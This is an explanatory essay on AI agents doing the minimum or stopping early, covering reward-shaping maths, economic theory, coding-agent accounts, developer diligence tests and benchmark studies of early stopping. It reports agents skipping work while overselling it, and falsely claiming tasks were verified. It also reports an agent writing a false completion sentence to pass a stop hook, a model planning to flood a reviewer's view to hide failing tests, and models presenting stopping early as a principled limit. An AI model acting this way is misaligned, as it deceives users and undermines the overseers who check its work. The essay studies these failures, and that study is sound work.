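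Length limits can penalize effort even if nobody intends them to. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives zero reward to any training run that uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives half the reward to a run that solves the task but gets cut off. If thorough runs hit the limit more often, they earn less on average, even though the reward has no term for length.

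Finally, an agent may settle on minimal work just because it finds such work first, even if there is no penalty for effort. Suppose that early in training 30% of the attempts at the shop's task tidy the date function and pass, 5% rebuild the duplicate search and pass, and the rest fail. Training reinforces each passing attempt equally, but six times as many of them are tidy-ups. Nothing in the reward favors the rebuild, and learning stops once every attempt passes.

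### One step of training

Once an agent passes a task reliably, even a small penalty on token use determines which attempts training favors. Suppose eight attempts all pass, one using 2,000 tokens and the other seven using 10,000 each. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, every attempt gets 1, so each attempt's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) is zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out that such a group gives training nothing useful to compare.

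If we now subtract 0.01 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens, the short attempt scores 0.98 and each long one scores 0.90. The average across all attempts is 0.91, so the short attempt's advantage is +0.07 and each long attempt's is −0.01. Training then makes the short attempt more likely and the long ones less likely, regardless of the quality of the work.

GRPO, the training method described earlier, also divides these numbers by the group's standard deviation, which turns them into large advantages of +2.65 and −0.38. A penalty a thousand times smaller would produce the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences. Cursor chose not to divide by the standard deviation because it found that doing so "massively" exaggerates small differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct.

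Failures in the group change the picture. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, work out the general case for a reward that charges passing attempts *c* per token and gives failures nothing. If a share *p* of the group passes, and the passing attempts have average length *M*, then a passing attempt of length *L* has the advantage

(1 − *p*) − *c*(*L* − *pM*)

The first term rewards passing and the second depends on length. When half the group fails, passing is worth 0.5, which outweighs the length term. When the whole group passes, the first term is zero and only the length term remains.

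In the earlier group of eight attempts at the shop's task, four failed, three passed with a tidy-up and one passed with a rebuild. If each tidy-up took 2,000 tokens and the rebuild took 10,000, the same charge gives each tidy-up an advantage of +0.50 and the rebuild +0.42, so training encourages both. Suppose the agent then improves until all eight attempts pass, seven with a tidy-up and one with a rebuild. Each tidy-up now has an advantage of +0.01 and the rebuild has −0.07, so training discourages the rebuild, even though it is the better solution.

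The reversal can happen even when some attempts still fail. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives the example of a group of 16 answers, 15 of them correct, in which a correct answer that is longer than average may get a negative advantage.

Developers can avoid much of this. Kim and colleagues generate training tasks that their agent solves only some of the time, and they discard any group of attempts that all pass before applying the length penalty. In groups with both passes and failures, the penalty still favours shorter passing attempts, but passing contributes more to the training signal.

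### What training experiments have found

If the model is right, a pass-or-fail reward with no penalty for effort should not consistently raise or lower effort, except where more effort affects the chance of passing. The evidence fits this prediction. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its final answers were right went from 2.2 to 6.8 turns of tool use per problem. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports an increase from 31.3 to 40.9 tool calls per run after reinforcement learning, although the agent learned to work more briefly on a sizable minority of tasks.

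In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy made about one tool call per image problem throughout training. When the model first went through a stage that rewarded tool use, it kept making three to five calls in the next stage, which gave no bonus for them. This is expected when many policies earn the same reward, because the agent's starting habits then determine which one it keeps.

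Deng and colleagues found a case where effort collapsed without a length penalty. They were training a model to judge whether programs written for coding contests were correct, and to prove a program wrong by finding an input that breaks it. In a trial, they rewarded only the verdict. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per run to below one, and the share of runs with no tool calls rose from 45% to over 70%. The reward rose throughout, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%.

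The cause was probably that 85% of the training programs were faulty, so a model could do well by calling every program faulty without checking. This is closer to reward hacking than to minimal-effort compliance, since a balanced set of programs would expose the guessing. But it still shows that a model can stop making an effort when effort adds little to the reward, even if effort isn't penalized. The researchers then moved most of the reward to finding an input that broke the program. A correct "faulty" verdict alone earned 0.05, and a working counterexample earned 0.75 on top of the smaller rewards.

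Explicit length penalties have clearer effects. Peng and colleagues trained small reasoning models on competition mathematics, with and without a fixed charge per token. For one of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, the charge had these effects on accuracy and average answer length:

| Test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.2%, 1,424 tokens | 77.2%, 224 tokens |
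| MATH500 (harder problems) | 89.5%, 2,843 tokens | 89.1%, 2,036 tokens |
| AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 30.8%, 7,994 tokens | 27.5%, 6,437 tokens |

The two versions also used slightly different training algorithms, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard problems, which need long reasoning, and too lenient on easy ones. Their own results don't fit this well, because performance fell most on the easiest test. Under the one-bar model, this could be because most of the remaining training signal comes from length when a model nearly always gets a problem right. The model could learn to be brief on those problems and then do the same in school mathematics, which wasn't in the training set.

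The remedy compares the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers, and weakens the length penalty when much of the group fails. It kept accuracy on GSM8K at 86.9% with answers of 672 tokens, and scored 29.8% on AIME. Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and the training could remove it without causing careless errors.

Deng and colleagues measured something closer to thoroughness, because their model had to keep testing a program until it found a fault. They deducted 0.6 from a run's reward if three conditions held: the run scored at least 0.9, it was longer than three-quarters of the group's top-scoring runs, and at least a quarter of the group shared the top score. These conditions limited the penalty to problems where the agent was doing well, so rare successes on hard problems were not penalized.

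With this penalty on at every step, the median run first shrank from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, and the model found a working counterexample for 62.3% of faulty programs, its best result in that comparison. When the median fell further, to 12,900 tokens, success dropped to 59.1% and the typical run went from ten turns to seven. The penalty had mostly cut waste at first, including runs that timed out, but later it seems to have cut useful checking. The researchers responded by switching the penalty on and off in phases. The three-point drop is modest and comes from a single comparison, but it is in the direction the theoretical model predicts.

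*ASTRA* (2026) shows that how a reward penalizes effort can strongly affect training. Its agents used tools to complete a set of subtasks. When the reward was the share of subtasks completed, with no penalty for tool calls, the number of turns shot up. When the reward was subtasks completed per tool call, the agents became overcautious and took far fewer turns. Training broke down in both cases. A reward that combined the two measures kept the number of turns stable.

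A threshold reward also causes a problem when every attempt fails. All the rewards are zero, so training has no effect, much as the agent in the model gains nothing by trying. Rewarding the share of tests passed should help, since a program that passes six tests out of ten would score higher than one that passes two. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards with the other settings held constant. A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek solved 40.6% of new problems on the first try after pass-or-fail training and 40.9% after training on the share of tests passed. Given sixteen tries, it solved 57.6% after pass-or-fail training and 55.6% after the alternative. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, did better on the first try after pass-or-fail training, solving 46.4% compared with 44.2%.

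These results provide little evidence about minimal-effort compliance, because the problems had correct solutions and the researchers measured how often models found them. The one-bar model is about how far passing work exceeds the bar, and none of the experiments in this section measured that.

### More than one kind of quality

The shop's agent neglected speed, which the tests didn't measure. Economists have studied this problem in human work for decades. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever the test covers. A footnote describes a South Carolina teacher who was caught giving her classes the test answers, which is reward hacking rather than neglect.

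In their central example, a contractor remodeling a house divides time between work the owner can measure, such as finishing on schedule, and work she can't, such as attention to detail. The pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus *α* for each unit of measured performance, and the contractor's cost depends only on the total time spent. The owner values both kinds of work, and the job is worthless to her without any attention to detail.

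Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus in this case is zero. Any positive bonus rewards hours spent on the schedule but not hours spent on detail, though both take the same effort. The contractor therefore spends all the time on the schedule, and the house is worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor still does some work, because the model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point. Up to that point, the contractor doesn't care how the hours are divided and is willing to follow the owner's wishes. The same kind of tie occurs in the one-bar model when λ is zero, but here it benefits the owner.

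Reinforcement learning has no direct equivalent of a fixed wage, because training doesn't change the model when every attempt gets the same reward. The closest option is to leave a task out of training and rely on what the model already tends to do.

#### Applying the theory to AI agents

Wang and Huang adapt this theory to AI agents in the theorem mentioned earlier. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has limited effort to divide among the dimensions. More effort on a dimension always improves it, but by less and less.

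Let *w* be the weight that the person asking gives to some dimension, and *r* the weight that the evaluation gives it. A number *a* between 0 and 1, which they call the alignment gap, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to the asker's own aims. The agent then behaves as if the dimension's weight were

- *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − *a*)*w* if it doesn't

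The proof compares these weights with the true ones. For a dimension the evaluation ignores, the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight is 1 − *a*. The ratio is higher for any dimension the evaluation covers, because *r* adds to the agent's weight. Since the budget is fixed, the agent shifts effort toward the dimensions with higher ratios and gives the ignored ones less than the asker would have chosen.

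Suppose the shop's owner cares equally about correctness and speed, the tests cover only correctness, and quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent has 100 units of effort to spend. The owner would like 50 on each, which gives a total quality of 14.1. If *w* and *r* are both 1 and *a* is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for speed, so it spends 80 units on correctness and 20 on speed, for a total of 13.4. At *a* = 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the total falls to 10.9.

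#### Is effort scarce for a model?

In this theory the agent always uses its whole budget, so the theory can explain why effort goes to the wrong place, but not why an agent stops with most of its budget unused, as the shop's agent presumably did. Wang and Huang justify the limit by noting that all computation is finite, but their proof works only if the limit binds, so that more effort on correctness means less on speed. A language model doesn't get tired, and one that stops after 2,000 tokens when it could have used 200,000 hasn't had to choose between the two.

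Some agents do reach the limit. When Deng and colleagues trained without length control, the share of runs they had to abort, nearly all for running out of time, rose from 13.6% to 26.6% within 50 training steps. The theorem fits runs like these well. When an agent stops with plenty of room left, a penalty on effort is a more plausible explanation. The two explanations can be combined, because a length penalty in effect adds brevity to the qualities being evaluated, and the agent must then divide its budget between saving tokens and speed.

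The theorem also assumes that the evaluation keeps rewarding improvement on whatever it covers, but a pass bar gives no reward for improvement beyond the bar. Suppose the shop's tests require 25 units of effort on correctness. Spending 50 units on correctness and 50 on speed passes, and this is the split the owner wants. An agent that has absorbed any of her aims, and loses nothing by using effort within its budget, therefore does best by choosing it. In this example, a bar does less damage than a graded reward for correctness alone, which would keep drawing effort away from speed. The bar becomes harmful again if the agent is worse off for using more effort.

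Wang and Huang expect neglect to get worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. If every pair can interact, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and forty give at least 820. An evaluator that covers three dimensions per tool would cover 55% of that minimum with ten tools and 15% with forty. Wang and Huang suggest testing this by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities its evaluation leaves out, but they haven't run the experiment.

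One objection is that a grader could judge the whole piece of work at once, without listing its dimensions. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the grader is. This reply doesn't hold in general, because a well-designed score can depend on many qualities. If the score equaled the owner's full valuation, counting correctness and speed in the right proportions, an agent that maximized it would divide its effort as she would. The agent neglects qualities that don't affect the score enough. Real graders will miss some of what the owner values, so some neglect is likely, but the number of scores they give doesn't predict how much.

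## What does it look like in coding work?

Coding is a good place to observe an agent doing less than it could, because a log records every file it opened and every command it ran. But the agent also decides what to tell the user. The shop's agent could have added a sentence to its report saying that it had left the slow duplicate search alone. The program would have been just as slow, but the owner would have known what to ask for next. The agent could also have falsely claimed that the program was now as fast as possible. Much of the evidence from coding doesn't distinguish between doing little, disclosing it and hiding it.

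### One researcher's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

The fullest first-hand account is the essay that Redwood Research published in April 2026. The researcher who wrote it had been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on unusually hard tasks. Many were large, difficult to check and unlike ordinary software engineering, and the agents often ran for a long time with nobody watching. The researcher expects these conditions to make the problems more common and more visible. The essay describes one expert's experience and gives few counts, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary programmer would run into these problems.

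On large tasks with loosely written instructions, Opus 4.5 "pretty consistently" left something out and then declared the task finished. It mostly skipped the harder parts and those whose absence wouldn't be noticed right away. Its final message often gave a long list of what it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or omitted the parts it had skipped.

For one of these tasks, a small research project, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse (the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A) and then test some further ideas. The agent was told that it was working on its own and should be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts or did less than it was asked to, and it didn't mention this in its report.

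In the most detailed case, the researcher wanted to convert a program written mostly in ordinary Python to asynchronous code, which can run one operation while it waits for another to finish. The new version also had to allow interruptions at various points. Opus 4.5 wrote a plan that covered the conversion and the testing. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept calling the old ones. The agent didn't add any of the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed.

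The agent's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. That is literally true, but it makes an unfinished conversion sound like a design decision. When the researcher asked how the new code worked, the agent didn't mention that the program never used it. It admitted this only when asked directly whether it had done the conversion. The researcher then told it to remove the old functions and switch everything over, and the agent again did only part of the job and didn't say so.

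The plan required a conversion, so the work was incomplete and the report was misleading. If passing the existing tests had been the only requirement, this would have been the most extreme form of minimal-effort compliance, since an agent that changed nothing would also have passed. The researcher suspects the agent was partly reluctant to touch the existing tests, which called the old functions. Some of that caution may have been reasonable, because editing tests can look like cheating.

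The tests that agents wrote for themselves fit the definition more closely. The agents favoured narrow unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, and chose ones they were confident of passing. They avoided end-to-end tests, which run the whole program as a user would. The program may still not work even if every narrow test is valid. The agents did a surprisingly poor job of end-to-end testing even when the researcher explicitly asked for it, and that no longer counts as compliance. The researcher is less sure of this pattern than of the others, and thinks poor judgment about how to test software partly explains it.

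The models also tended to put in less effort late in a long session. Opus 4.5 could process 200,000 tokens at once and often finished just before reaching that limit. If the researcher then gave it more to do, it seemed to do it "in the most minimal way possible". Opus 4.6 can process a million tokens, but it tended to start cutting work short at around 500,000 to 700,000.

Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which the researcher attributes mostly to the extra room. But it cheated far more often, well over half the time on some kinds of task. This suggests that laziness and cheating are different problems, since otherwise we would expect them to rise and fall together. The evidence is weak, though, because the researcher had started using agents on tasks that invite cheating at about the time Opus 4.6 came out.

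Some of the worst reports were not caused by a lack of effort. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new development machines and told the researcher that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. When the researcher found the machines unusable and asked about them, the agent already knew about the failure. It could have reported the errors without doing any more work.

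### Trying to make the agent finish

The researcher first gave the agent written guidance to work thoroughly and overcome its bias toward stopping early. Opus 4.5 often ignored this guidance.

An exit checklist worked better. It required the agent to compare its work with the instructions, among other steps, before stopping. But the agent would fix some of the problems it found and then skip through the remaining steps, or it would record a problem as future work instead of fixing it. The researcher repeatedly had to insist that it return to the top of the list after each round of fixes.

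Next, the researcher required the agent to start a reviewer, a separate instance of the model that checked whether the work followed the instructions. This helped further. But when the reviewer pointed out that something was missing, the agent sometimes replied that it had no time, although nobody had set a time limit. When an agent did have a budget, it used the budget as a reason to stop. The researcher advises setting budgets higher than one would otherwise want and avoiding any hint that the agent should hurry.

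The agent still wouldn't follow the checklist properly until the researcher added a stop hook, software that steps in whenever the agent tries to end its work. The hook let the agent stop only after it had written a set sentence, something like "I have thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist". Sometimes the agent wrote this when it was plainly untrue. Without the hook, it could have just left work out, but now it had to make a false statement to stop without finishing. Elsewhere in the essay, the researcher reports never having seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and this comes close to an exception.

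Anthropic found a more elaborate evasion while monitoring its own use of Claude Opus 4.8, a later model. A second model reviewed the most recent 400 kilobytes of the agent's transcript and sent the agent back to work if it found signs of failing tests. Opus 4.8 read the script that was sending it back and decided that some of the failing tests didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to print enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the portion the reviewer could see. This is reward hacking, because the plan would fail if the reviewer could see the whole transcript. Anthropic describes attempts to get around such graders as very rare.

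Redwood Research's last remedy was to split up the work. A planning agent divided a large task into smaller ones, reviewed what each worker had done, and created a new task for anything missing. Sometimes several agents attempted the same task and a reviewer picked the best result.

Together these measures mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but the work took longer and came out bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Without one, the agent skipped parts of the task for no good reason. The researcher found no wording that reliably produced something in between, and settled for a shorter checklist with separate checks by other agents.

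Those checks also made the reports more honest, since reviewers often told workers that they were greatly overselling their results. But a worker's write-up could persuade the reviewer as well as the user. When agents briefed their own reviewers, their instructions sometimes led to a much gentler review. Reviewers did better when the researcher told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for, which requires someone to anticipate it. The researcher estimated that prompts and reviewers tailored to the problem solved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another, and that a general-purpose version would have done worse.

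### Reports from other users

Stella Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code, which she published on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2026, covers far more work than a single researcher could describe. According to Nolan, she found that the agent had stopped thinking deeply, quit its reasoning early and avoided responsibility. Her complaints concern how much work the agent did or how well it did it, not whether it was open with its users about the result.

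If Anthropic's explanation is right and an attempt to make the model more concise helped cause the laziness, the audit's nearly 7,000 sessions may largely document a temporary problem in one product. The audit would then be better evidence of how quickly a coding agent can become lazy than of how lazy coding agents usually are. The explanation also fits the one-bar model, since pressure to be concise penalizes effort.

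In Russell's story about the 80 files, the agent left most of them unopened and hid this by reporting on them all. Fortune got the story second-hand, and it doesn't show how often this happens. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible software tasks, including a change to code that didn't exist. Failing at an impossible task doesn't show a lack of effort, but a false report of success would mislead a user in the same way.

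### Promising one method and using another

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, ran what amounts to an experimental version of the 80-file case. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, each had 50 files to check, and a tool that could process many files in a single call. Shin compared what the models promised with what the log showed:

compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model agreed to the method − share in which it followed the method

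No model read the files one by one in any of the 60 sessions that used the plainest wording, "check these files". Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do so in all ten of its sessions but never did.

That result depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. When they explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o never did. In another experiment, a single corrective message fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions. Removing the tool for batch work raised compliance from 0% to about 75%.

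Compliance also varied with the kind of task:

| What the model had to do | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Mask personal information before analysing the data | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

The masking task is the most worrying. The models had no batch tool to use as a shortcut and simply left out a step. Reading 50 files in one batch, by contrast, may produce exactly the findings the user wanted, and it is sensible if the user only asked for the files to be checked. The fault is then in promising to read them individually. Low compliance in this study can therefore mean anything from a harmless shortcut accompanied by a false promise to a serious breach of privacy.

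Shin also argues that a gap is inevitable when training rewards a model's words without observing its actions. The proof shows that if a policy earns the highest possible reward for its words, another policy can earn the same reward and serve the user better. This resembles the tie in the one-bar model when effort carries no penalty. The reward doesn't favor the better policy, but the proof doesn't show that training must end up with a worse one.

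The study's practical lesson is to check the log. Nine people read only what the models had written and tried to judge whether they had followed the method. In 15 sessions the model had followed it, but the majority of readers recognised none of them, so agents that had done the work couldn't show it through their text alone. Language models acting as judges were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and 60% at best. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, which suggests that the text carries some information, but not enough to rely on. A program that scored the logs was right at least 95% of the time. All six models are now old, so the rates may be a poor guide to current agents.

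### What Anthropic measures

Developers can set up tests that measure effort separately from honesty, which is hard to do with user complaints. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes several small tests of what Anthropic calls diligence.

In the test for lazy investigation, Anthropic gives the model a small, deliberately misleading codebase. For example, one function silently caps a number that another function passes to it, and the model has to work out which value the program will use. A model that guesses from the names gets it wrong, and it has to follow the number through several files to answer correctly.

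The code summary test deals with honesty instead. Anthropic shows the model the transcript of a coding job that went partly wrong, with failing tests, missing features or unapproved design decisions. It then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that the model seems to have done a great job. Because another model did the original work and the tested model is asked for a summary rather than fixes, the test measures only whether it reports the problems.

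In a third test, the model has to produce a result from data with a few faulty entries or from code that handles such entries badly. Models that fail usually notice the flaw but report the misleading number anyway.

Anthropic repeated these tests in June 2026 on Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5 but without some of its safeguards.

| Test | Earlier model | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
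|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy investigation: wrong answers | 25% (Opus 4.7) | 0% | one question wrong |
| Code summary: problems not mentioned | 27.6% (Mythos Preview) | 3.7% | slightly more than Opus 4.8 |
| Flawed results: false numbers reported | above 0% in every earlier model | 0% | every flaw identified |

Summaries became much more honest, with the failure rate falling from 27.6% to 3.7%. Anthropic calls this a five-fold drop, but it is more than seven-fold. None of these tests measures minimal-effort compliance, though. A lazy investigation counts only when it leads to a wrong answer, so a model would pass if it guessed correctly or gave a correct but superficial answer to a question that deserved more.

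An example from the test of flawed results comes closer to minimal-effort compliance. A user wanted a script to report the median age in a set of records as well as the mean. Two of the 42 records had no age, and the existing script counted those people as zero years old. Opus 4.8 added the median and corrected the mean, acknowledged that this went slightly beyond the request, and explained how to undo it. Mythos 5 made only the requested change, but it described the zeros as the script's convention, warned that they lowered both figures, and offered a one-line fix. Some users would prefer this, since other reports might depend on the old mean, and the warning let them decide.

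#### Beyond the small tests

Anthropic calls its diligence tests "toy" evaluations and warns that they are too short to predict much about long sessions, where these failures are most likely. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it hesitated and stopped early. It often paused to ask unnecessary questions, and it had a habit of telling users to go to bed. Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the safety assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview pointed out that staff had prominently discussed Opus 4.8's tendency to stop early and present this as a principled limitation. Stopping this way leaves work undone and also gives the user a reason not to ask for more.

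Early users of Mythos 5 made similar complaints. Anthropic lists "laziness" and "context anxiety" among the main themes of their feedback, including cases where the model abandoned complex tasks for unclear reasons.

Anthropic also examined 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version of the model. In 16 (about 2%), the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case, it rebuilt a revenue report and said it had verified the result "end-to-end". It had run several preliminary checks but never the report itself, which failed as soon as the user tried it. In another 41 cases, the model stated an unverified guess as fact.

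These figures probably miss some failures, because Claude did the sorting, and the Redwood Research essay describes how easily one instance of a model can persuade another that its work is fine. They also cover only false claims, so an agent that did the minimum and described it accurately, like the one in the shop, wouldn't appear among the 16.

To find out why Mythos 5 stopped early, Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. During a long session spent speeding up code for a processor, the model stopped and summarised its work. The translations repeatedly mentioned being tired and a growing risk of introducing bugs, though the model's text never mentioned tiredness. In another case, a user asked for an exhaustive search of a collection of papers. The model made one search and reported that nothing relevant existed. The translations referred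 to a nearly exhausted token budget, but 2.43 million tokens remained.

If the translations are right, the users in these cases never learned the real reason for stopping. But the tool's output is sometimes fabricated, so it is weaker evidence than the log. In the search, the log alone shows that the agent did far less than the user asked.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored better than its predecessors on the company's broad audit of behaviour. But Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently while unsure. More effort wouldn't necessarily have fixed these, since the model could have admitted its doubt in one sentence.

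#### A forecast for April 2027

In April 2026 the researcher at Redwood Research gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problems in the essay would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both estimates refer to tasks as hard for 2027 models as the essay's tasks were for Opus 4.6. Better scores on a fixed set of tests therefore wouldn't be enough to confirm either prediction, because an agent may handle last year's tasks well and still cut corners on harder ones.

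The researcher was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. So far, Anthropic's evidence suggests the opposite, if anything. Its models became much more likely to mention failures in a summary, but in June users were still complaining that Mythos 5 stopped before finishing complex tasks.

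## Do agents on research and other long tasks stop too early?

Users complained that Mythos 5 abandoned complex tasks, but their complaints don't show how much better the work would have been if the model had kept going. This is easier to measure on open-ended tasks with a time budget. For example, an agent that has to make a program as fast as possible can usually make it a little faster, so its score can keep rising, and researchers can measure how much of the allowed time it left unused.

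Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*, built 36 tasks of this kind, which range from speeding up a sorting routine to fine-tuning a language model. Each one starts from a program that works but performs poorly, and the agent has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. On the speed tasks the score is

½ × log(starting time / agent's time) / log(starting time / reference time)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The reference is a human-written solution that the agent never sees.

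Suppose the shop's program were such a task, with the ten-minute rebuild as the reference. The tidied date function would score 0.001, the rebuild would score 0.5, and a program that finished in one minute would score 1. All three would get full marks on the shop's own tests.

One AutoLab task gave agents two hours to speed up a calculation that language models rely on. The starting program took about 750 milliseconds, and the human reference solution took 100. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds by measuring and revising its code 44 times. Grok 4-20 made very little progress and stopped after running the evaluation script once. Across the benchmark, Xu and colleagues found that persistence predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did.

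### When agents stop

Zheng, Chen and colleagues' *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) is the most detailed study of stopping. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on AutoLab, with three runs per task, and analysed the 665 runs with complete records. They also analysed 1,517 public runs of nine models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6, on FrontierSWE, a set of 34 software engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit. Both benchmarks count only an agent's best submission, so continuing to work can't lower its score.

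| | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended early | 65.6% | 77.4% |
| Median share of the budget those runs used | 32% | 53% |
| Last submission was a new best | 26% | 30% |
| Other submissions in the same runs that were new bests | 47% | 44% |

The AutoLab figure covers only runs that the agent itself ended. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but 98.5% of the runs that ended early did so soon after a submission, which suggests that the agent had handed in its work.

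Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment to find out what stopping depended on. The agents tended to stop right after submitting something, even if it hadn't improved their score. A run with a high score was no more likely to stop than one with a low score.

On AutoLab, 86.7% of the agents that stopped claimed in their final message to have completed the task, and 26.4% claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or the point of diminishing returns. Another run of the same model overtook 24% of the runs that claimed an optimum, compared with 46% of those that made other claims of completion. The claims are therefore somewhat informative, but a user shouldn't accept them without checking.

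There is a little evidence of satisficing. On FrontierSWE, the chance of stopping rose by about 7 percentage points just after a run passed the median final score of other models. But passing their 75th percentile had no detectable effect, and on AutoLab the effect of passing the median wasn't significant. About 11% of the AutoLab stops happened without the agent deciding to stop. It announced its next step and ended its turn, wrote a command as plain text without running it, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there.

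### What the unused time was worth

Stopping early is a shortfall only if the agent could have used the remaining time well. Zheng and colleagues matched each run that ended early with runs of the same model on the same task that were still in progress and had scores within five points of it. By the deadline, the matched runs had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Stricter matching on AutoLab, which also considered recent progress, gave gains of between 4.7 and 8.4 points.

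However, matching can't rule out that the runs that kept going had more left to try. So Zheng and colleagues also used the recorded runs to estimate what would happen if a fresh run started whenever an agent quit, within the original budget. Keeping the better result added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that quit earliest on AutoLab, gained much more there, at 13.4 and 7.3 points. These gains show that the leftover time was useful, but not whether the original agent would have improved its result by continuing, which neither benchmark tested.

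In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 12 or 24 hours to improve software for training and running AI systems, and used a stop hook to keep them working. In three runs that the researchers selected, agents that had declared their work complete went on to improve their scores by 7.3%, 14.0% and 24.8%. These agents clearly could have done more before declaring their work complete, but three selected runs can't show how common such gains are.

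Of their 150 runs, 135 improved in the second half of the budget. The median gain was only 3.05% among runs that had scored anything by halfway, although 33 runs gained more than 10%. On *EdgeBench* (2026), which also does not let agents stop early, Zheng and colleagues calculate that 31% to 43% of the improvement between hours two and twelve came after hour six.

Stopping early lost five to seven points on average, which is too little to call the typical early stop minimal-effort compliance. The term fits better where a model lost 13 points, or where an agent said it was finished but could have gained a quarter more speed.

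#### When stopping makes sense

Some of the unused time was still not worth using. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, two runs of the model GLM-5.2 had each gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run at 65 points later gained 22.7 more, while the run at 91 gained only 1.0. A rule that ends a run after a long stall would have treated both the same way.

In their data, a stall made an improvement less likely to come soon but no smaller when it came. Its size depended on headroom, meaning how far a run was below the level that other runs reach on the task. Their stopping model puts the two together. The expected benefit of one more step is

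(chance of an improvement × its expected size) − cost of the time

Suppose both runs have a 10% chance of improving in the next step, and an improvement would add 20 points to the first run and 2 to the second. The expected gain is then 2 points for the first and 0.2 for the second. If the step costs the equivalent of half a point, the first run should continue, for a net expected gain of 1.5 points, and the second should stop.

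Zheng and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to the recorded runs. It scored 69.2 on AutoLab using, on average, half the budget for each task. Simpler rules approached that score only with three-quarters of the budget. The rule helped DeepSeek V4 Pro most, by 14.2 points, because that model often kept working on these open-ended tasks after it had stopped making useful progress.

### Research without an automatic score

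Many research questions have no score for an agent to track. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper worthy of a leading conference. The researchers behind the original papers reviewed the agent's two papers and rejected both.

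Both runs spent less than half of the money available. In one, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had again recommended rejection.

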